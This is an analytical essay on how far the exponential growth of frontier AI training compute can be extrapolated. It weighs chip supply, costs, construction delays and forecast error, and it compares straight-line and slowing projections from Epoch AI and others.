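If the share starts at 2% and doubles every year, it is 4% after one year, 16% after three and 64% after five, and it reaches 100% after log2 50 = 5.6 years. A starting share of 2% is reasonable because Grok 4's chip-hours equal 100,000 H100s working for 100 days, and the Epoch AI estimates imply that companies bought about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024.

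Changing the assumptions doesn't postpone the date by much. Halving the initial share to 1% adds one year. Using older chips as well adds about nine months, because when sales grow 2.5x a year, the whole stock is only 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If runs lengthen 1.5x a year until they last twelve months, the date moves from 5.6 to 7.6 years away. The practical limit would come sooner, because nobody can devote every chip to one model. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. A single run would reach a third of new chips in four years.

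Whether the share has been growing up to now is less certain. According to the Epoch AI article on run length, the computing power behind frontier runs has grown about 2.4x a year, almost the same as the stock of Nvidia chips at 2.3x, which would mean the share has barely changed. But the article's regression with run length held fixed gives 3.2x, which would mean the share has been rising by about 40% a year.

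The evidence is clearer for whole companies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. The total was probably still below half with xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta included. OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed its data-centre capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its chips also became more efficient, so its computing power grew about 4x a year. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for advertising, video feeds and cloud customers.

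Leading developers have thus grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute, and they still have room to do so. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two start with 20% of the total stock of compute and grow theirs 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that they can't keep outgrowing the industry, so sustaining their pace would require the industry to grow faster, which depends largely on money.

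### What the growth costs

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4x a year. Epoch AI's current dashboard gives 3.5x. The higher rate fits the dashboard's other figures. Training compute grows 5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x, so cost should grow 5 / 1.49 = 3.4x. For cost to grow only 2.4x, performance per dollar would have to roughly double every year.

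The table starts from Grok 4's estimated $490 million in July 2025.

| Growth in cost per year | July 2030 | July 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4x | $39 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| 3.5x | $260 billion | $135 trillion |

The last figure is more than the world now produces in a year. Even $260 billion in 2030 is hard to reconcile with the supercomputer trend projected by Pilz and colleagues, in which the largest system costs $200 billion. Training-cost estimates count only part of the hardware's price, so a $260 billion run would need hardware worth several times that. Hardware costs in the projection grow 1.9x a year, more slowly than the training costs estimated by Cottier and colleagues, partly because training costs also rise when runs get longer and because they include research staff.

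Keeping chip sales growing at 2.5x a year is expensive too. According to the Epoch AI article of May 2026, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with the 49% gain in performance per dollar, that gives the 2.5x growth in sales (1.7 × 1.49). The article puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 70% growth would raise it to $14 trillion, more than a tenth of today's world output. Unless chips improve faster, sustaining even the slower line would require a very different economy within ten years.

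Frontier developers would reach this problem sooner. Epoch AI calculates that once they are using most of the available chips, total spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep their compute growing 4x a year. It thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without that, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips and the chips would still improve.

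In the short run, money looks less scarce. A case study of Anthropic from August 2026 concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which makes it much easier to pay for chips. However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an analysis from June 2026 in which capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings.

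### Longer waits for larger projects

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for the hardware. Epoch AI argues in a newsletter article that the wait lengthens as projects grow, because larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
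| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Few would commit a trillion dollars at once to something with such uncertain returns. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. If each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait for results, the delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the article appeared, and its spending had grown 2.2x in a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expects it around 2035, an average growth rate of about 1.5x a year.

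The size of the delay is a rough guess. Elsewhere in the article, the estimate is eight months for each tenfold increase, and Epoch AI says four is plausible. Developers can also shorten the waits. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. A company can apply for permits before it has the money, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay for several stages at once. If investors could better predict a model's earnings from benchmarks, they wouldn't have to wait for its release.

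The slowdown had not arrived by 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025 and faster growth than the 2.2x the article took as the trend before any delays. But a gigawatt site now takes two years to build, which fits the table well, and the most serious delay, the wait for new chip factories, applies only at a scale that no single developer has reached.

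The argument is also about a company's total compute, not its largest training run. Final training runs use a small part of a developer's chips, so Epoch AI thinks developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by giving these runs a larger share. The line for training compute could therefore stay straight after growth in total compute had slowed.

### Growth until 2030 or an earlier slowdown

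The best-known case for continued growth is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examines whether training compute can keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. That rate is faster than the peak growth in mobile phone adoption (2x a year) or the growth in solar capacity from 2001 to 2010 (1.5x a year). The study considers four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and a "latency wall", the minimum time a training run takes, however many chips share the work, because its steps must happen in sequence.

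*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030. Power is likely to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. The increase in compute over the models available when the paper was published would be similar to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The paper assesses technical feasibility, so it doesn't establish that anyone will pay for such a run.

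The ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 400 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4, it would reach the ceiling in late 2029, and at 5x a year it would get there that spring. According to the study, going further would take vastly more energy infrastructure, new power plants, fast networks between distant data centres and a large expansion of chip production. The study doesn't cover the years up to 2035, so it doesn't support a line drawn that far.

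Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also concludes that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue to 2030. It lists the most likely causes of a departure from these trends as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems that automate much of AI research. Such automation could speed growth up instead of slowing it.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that the change will come earlier, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. It predicts that progress in scale like that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years, and that developers will run out of natural text at about the time growth slows. On a logarithmic chart, the slowdown would make the line a third or a quarter as steep, reducing growth of 5x a year to 1.5x to 1.7x.

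The feasibility study's ceiling and the essay's slowdown fall within about two years of each other, and the limits on run length and on developers' share of chips point to the same period. For the next few years, the forecasts differ mainly on whether growth slows in 2028 or 2030. The ten-year multiplier depends far more on how fast compute grows after that. If compute grew 5x a year for three more years and then at the essay's slower rates for seven, it would increase 2,100- to 5,300-fold over the decade, compared with almost ten million-fold on the straight line.

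## How far a straight line can be extended

Anyone who extends the compute line, whether by two years or by twenty, relies on the same argument:

1. The logarithm of training compute has risen steadily.
2. The causes of that rise will persist over the horizon, the period between the last data point and the date of the forecast.
3. Compute will not reach a limit within the horizon.
4. Therefore the line will continue to the end of the horizon.

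Compute has grown steadily in the past, and that is equally true whether a forecast covers two years or ten. The forecast also assumes that the causes of this growth will continue and that no limit will interrupt it. Both assumptions have to hold in every year of the forecast, so both become less likely as it gets longer. The likelihood of the second falls faster, because each additional year requires several times as much compute as the year before.

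### How short extrapolations have turned out

The best evidence for the line is that it has held for several years. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and calculated how much compute the largest models of 2023 would have used if growth had been 4x or 5x a year. The results were 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model that year. The estimates of their actual compute are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The table extends the same test to Grok 4 and adds two other growth rates.

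| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 6.9x | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Estimate for the real model | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

All three models fall between the 4x and 5x rows, which is impressive for a forecast of up to five years. But Epoch AI estimated those two rates from data up to May 2024, which already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the earlier data, in which compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the ten largest. Epoch AI rightly calls the projection from these rates "reasonably consistent" with what followed, but the test was easy to pass because the predictions from the two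 rates differ by a factor of about 9 for GPT-4 and 50 for Grok 4.

A forecaster interested in the largest models would probably have chosen that group's rate, 6.9x. That forecast would have been too high by a factor of 3 for GPT-4, 6 for Gemini Ultra and 12 for Grok 4.

Epoch AI has also tested its method on the number of models instead of the size of the largest one. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI extended the compute trend separately from data ending in 2022 and data ending in 2019 to predict how many new models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The two-year predictions missed by 5 models on average and the five-year predictions by 8.5. Epoch AI considers its projections less reliable beyond five years.

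### Moore's law as a precedent

It is harder to show that the causes of growth will persist. People who defend extending the line can reply that the causes have already changed several times and growth has continued. Since 2012, the largest training runs have moved from image classifiers to game-playing systems to language models, and their hardware has grown from two gaming cards to 100,000 specialised chips. Epoch AI relies on this record, noting that the trends behind its projections have been stable across 15 years of such shifts.

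For longer horizons, the usual precedent is Moore's law, an exponential trend that lasted for decades and also continued through many changes of technique. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) includes 38 years of transistor prices, which fell by about 39% a year, or by a factor of roughly 100 million over the whole period.

But compute grows much faster than Moore's law. Doubling every two years for fifty years gives

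2^25 ≈ 34 million

and a quantity that grows 5x a year gets there in

ln (34 million) / ln 5 = 10.8 years

How long the trend can continue seems to depend more on how much compute has grown than on how many years have passed, because the budgets, power supplies and chip factories it needs all have to grow with it. Measured by scale, ten more years of compute growth are comparable to almost fifty years of Moore's law. If the causes of growth instead weakened with time, a trend that has lasted since about 2010 could have decades left.

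Growth can exceed that precedent, though. The compute used to train notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, or about 670 million-fold in total, far more than fifty years of Moore's law. This was possible partly because early training runs cost almost nothing. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the line Ben Cottier fitted to the costs of 124 systems rises from $0.02 in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. Growth over the next ten years would start from a much higher cost, since Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train.

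### How the error grows with the horizon

Even if no limit intervenes, a forecast becomes less accurate the further it reaches. Farmer and Lafond offer a way to calculate how much less. They treat a technological trend as a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If y is the logarithm of compute, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, or average yearly growth, and n(t) is that year's random shock, with a standard deviation of K. The forecaster estimates μ from m years of past growth and extends it over a horizon of τ years. Two errors result:

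- The shocks of the next τ years accumulate. Each has a variance of K², so together they have a variance of K²τ.
- The estimate of μ is itself uncertain. As an average of m yearly changes, it has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in μ by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

The total is

forecast variance = K² (τ + τ²/m)

Accumulated shocks dominate at short horizons, and the error in the slope dominates once the horizon is longer than the data window.

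Suppose there are 14 years of data and K is 0.3 OOM, so that a typical year's growth is above or below the trend by a factor of 2. At three years the standard deviation is 0.3 × √(3 + 9/14) = 0.57 OOM, or a factor of about 4. At ten years it is 0.3 × √(10 + 100/14) = 1.24 OOM, or a factor of 17. With growth of 5x a year, the ten-year multiplier is 9.8 million, and one standard deviation either side gives a range from 560,000 to 170 million. If the model is right, compute has about a two-in-three chance of falling in that range.

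The value of 0.3 for K is an assumption. It may be too high, since a line rising 5x a year from GPT-3 overshoots GPT-4 by only a factor of 1.4, and one from GPT-4 overshoots Grok 4 by a factor of 1.8. But two intervals are too few to estimate K, and data on other technologies suggest that it could be higher. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, and fitted this relationship in two ways. For growth of 5x a year, one fit gives a K of 0.31 OOM and the other 0.54. Both fits extrapolate well beyond the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year.

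The simple formula also seems to underestimate forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond tested their model by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the five most recent yearly changes. In 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel more slowly than independent ones would. The next table shows one standard deviation of forecast error as a factor in either direction.

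| Horizon | K = 0.3 | K = 0.3, squared errors doubled | K = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 3.7 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 5 years | 6.0 | 13 | 26 |
| 10 years | 17 | 57 | 170 |

(Farmer and Lafond also multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K has to be estimated from the same data. With 14 years of data, this raises the ten-year factor in the first column from 17 to 22.)

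The shaded band around a fitted line on a chart is usually much narrower than the range from a random walk. For the ten largest models, Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth, 4.9x to 5.7x a year, changes the ten-year multiplier by only about a factor of 2 either way. The random walk with K at 0.3 gives a 90% range of a factor of 110 either way.

Ordinary regression gives a narrow band because it assumes that the line is fixed and that each model deviates from it independently. If compute didn't grow for a year, the regression forecast would still return to the old line, making up the missing factor of 5, while the random walk forecast would resume growth from the lower level and stay 5 times below the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. It also seems more realistic for compute, since a company that delays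 a data centre by a year doesn't usually build the next one a year early.

Even this wider range doesn't allow for a change in the underlying trend, because the formula keeps μ constant. If K is 0.3, the formula gives less than a 1% chance that training compute will grow by 2.5x a year or less over the next ten years, where 2.5x is the current growth rate of new chip capacity. If K is 0.54, the chance is 9%. Both seem far too low, because a training run can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. The formula also treats growth far above the line as just as likely as growth far below it, although limits on chips, power and money only slow growth.

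The historical test only partly covers changes of regime. Some of the 53 cost trends broke, and the measured errors include those breaks. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of a trend can't know whether the technology will end up in that group. The data also track unit costs, which can fall without using up anyone's budget, whereas much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending.

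### Limits that arrive within the horizon

The claim that compute growth will not hit a limit before about 2030 is well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that, at the current growth rate, training runs would use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and that chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. It expects the largest runs to need 4 to 16 GW of power. The main uncertainty it identifies is whether investment will continue at a similar level.

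These limits are uncertain, but even a much higher limit would not extend an exponential trend for long. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimates that the chips available in that year would allow a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one, but compute that grows 5x a year would cover that gap in 2.4 years.

Even if the United States spent the same share of its GDP on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, it could get only around two years ahead of the existing trend in training compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* calculates that this spending, $244 billion a year for three years, could fund a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

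A line to 2035 requires much more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a preprint about the physical requirements of computation, fits twelve models from 2012 to 2026 and finds growth of about 3.5x a year. Even this relatively slow rate multiplies compute by 80,000 between 2026 and 2035, to about 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP. The preprint splits that figure into two factors:

growth in compute = growth in energy × growth in computation per unit of energy

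If chips became 100 times more efficient in those nine years, the largest run would still need 800 times as much energy. Training Grok 3 took slightly more compute than the preprint's starting point and drew about 110 MW. A run that lasted as long but used 800 times the energy would draw 88 GW, almost nine times what all the world's AI chips recently drew.

Compute growth may already be slowing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, suggests that power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the main limits, though public data can't confirm this.

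### Forecasts that bend the line

Long-range forecasters usually replace the straight line with a curve that becomes less steep. They have to decide when growth slows and to what rate, and both decisions are partly guesswork.

In her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Under these assumptions, compute grows about 1.9x a year, or 500-fold over a decade, until spending reaches the limit around 2040. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

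Cotra's starting point was accurate. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so her $1 billion run would have used 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost roughly half as much. Her growth rates were less accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that she had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute.

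Forecasters can also predict a slowdown much too early. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, made in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The superforecasters' long-run answers imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years and the price of compute halves every 4.1 years, so compute would grow only 12-fold in a decade.

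Cottier's 2023 forecast shows how much a milestone's date depends on the assumed slowdown in growth. He estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the historical growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year gave 2032, with a 90% interval of 2031–2036. For his best guess, he started from $380 million in 2025 and reduced growth to 0.2 OOM a year because he expected spending growth to slow. These changes moved the date to 2040 and widened the interval to 2033–2062. He warned that the adjustments relied partly on intuition.

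His starting cost, like Cotra's compute, turned out to be close to the estimate for Grok 4. His growth rate is more doubtful. He based it partly on a fit to large-scale systems, and he acknowledged that the two AlphaGo outliers in that fit make later growth look slower. If costs grew from Grok 4's $490 million at Epoch AI's later estimates of 2.4x to 3.5x a year, they would reach $233 billion between 2030 and 2032.

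In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, compares a straight line with a bent one. Both start from GPT-4, which he dates to 2022, when its training finished. On the straight line, compute doubles every 7 months. On the bent line, the doubling time for costs starts at 9.7 months and lengthens by 1.5 months every year, and chips stop improving by 2035. Scharre calls the rate at which cost growth slows arbitrary and presents neither line as a prediction.

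| Year | Straight line (FLOP, cost) | With cost and hardware limits (FLOP, cost) | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26, $280 million | 1.8 × 10^26, $220 million | 1.3 |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10^27, $3.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^27, $1.2 billion | 3 |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^29, $50 billion | 1.9 × 10^28, $4.3 billion | 15 |
| 2033 | 1.0 × 10^31, $600 billion | 8.1 × 10^28, $12 billion | 120 |
| 2036 | 3.5 × 10^32, $8 trillion | 2.1 × 10^29, $30 billion | 1,700 |

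By 2036 the straight line reaches 17 million times GPT-4's compute, and the limited one reaches 10,000 times. For the first few years the two are so close that they are hard to distinguish using data. In 2025 they differed by less than a factor of 2, and Grok 4's compute is consistent with both. The largest training runs of 2027 will be a better test, if developers publish enough about them.

The spending assumed in the limited projection looks too low. A run in 2036 would cost $30 billion, no more than Scharre thought a large company could already spend in a year, and companies' capital spending has risen sharply since he wrote. His assumption about chips may also be too pessimistic. But doubling the budget in 2036 would only double the compute, so correcting either assumption by a modest factor would leave most of the 1,700-fold gap.

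In its 2025 projection of model counts, Epoch AI assumed that compute would grow 4.6x a year until 2030, when the largest cluster would cost $200 billion, and that investment in the largest cluster would then grow only 20% a year. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 30% a year and training runs stop getting longer, compute grows about 1.6x a year after 2030. It then increases 19,000-fold from 2025 to 2035, compared with 4.2 million-fold at the earlier rate. Epoch AI also modelled a low case of $30 billion and a high case of $1 trillion for the largest cluster in 2030. It had first used $300 billion for the middle case and $2 trillion for the high case, but lowered both after adding up the power that all the projected training runs would need.

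Some forecasts also estimate how the slowdown would affect what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, extends the trend from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the time horizon doubles every 218 days, it reaches one month of human work after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. The paper also says that limits on compute will probably slow the trend somewhat, though more investment in algorithms could partly offset this.

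Whitfill and colleagues calculated how large the delay could be. They used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth continues near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate. In their model, AI systems that succeed half the time at one-month tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

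The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. A milestone that systems reach before 2028 isn't delayed. A straight line can therefore be a good guide to the next two years but a poor one to the next ten.

The forecast would be wrong if AI systems sped up AI research without needing more chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes substantial automation of research as likely once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring forward the date when AI can complete one-month tasks. Capability growth could therefore accelerate even while compute growth slowed.

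### What a sound extrapolation states

A reader can judge an extrapolation only if it states the data window, the horizon, the multiplier with its interval, and the inputs that the growth would require. For the data window, the forecaster should give the years covered, say which models the fit includes, and identify the latest reliable data point. For example:

*Compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. If growth continues for three years, compute will increase 125-fold, with a likely range of 33- to 470-fold. A 100-day run would need about 12.5 million H100-equivalents and cost about $21 billion.*

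The range comes from the random-walk formula, using 14 years of data and K = 0.3. The number of chips is calculated by assuming Grok 4's utilisation, and the cost by assuming growth of 3.5x a year. The table shows the same calculation for longer horizons.

| Horizon from July 2025 | Multiplier (one standard deviation) | Training compute | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
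| 3 years | 125 (33 to 470) | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 12.5 million | $21 billion |
| 5 years | 3,100 (520 to 19,000) | 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP | 310 million | $260 billion |
| 10 years | 9.8 million (560,000 to 170 million) | 5 × 10^33 FLOP | 980 billion | $135 trillion |

About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the three-year forecast is hard to reach but possible. The five-year figure is eight times the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. The compute in the ten-year forecast would be unaffordable, and even the low end of its range is far above every bent projection described here.

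A forecaster who wants a figure for 2035 has to state when growth slows and how fast compute grows afterwards. If growth falls from 5x to 1.6x a year, each year's delay in the slowdown roughly triples the 2035 figure.
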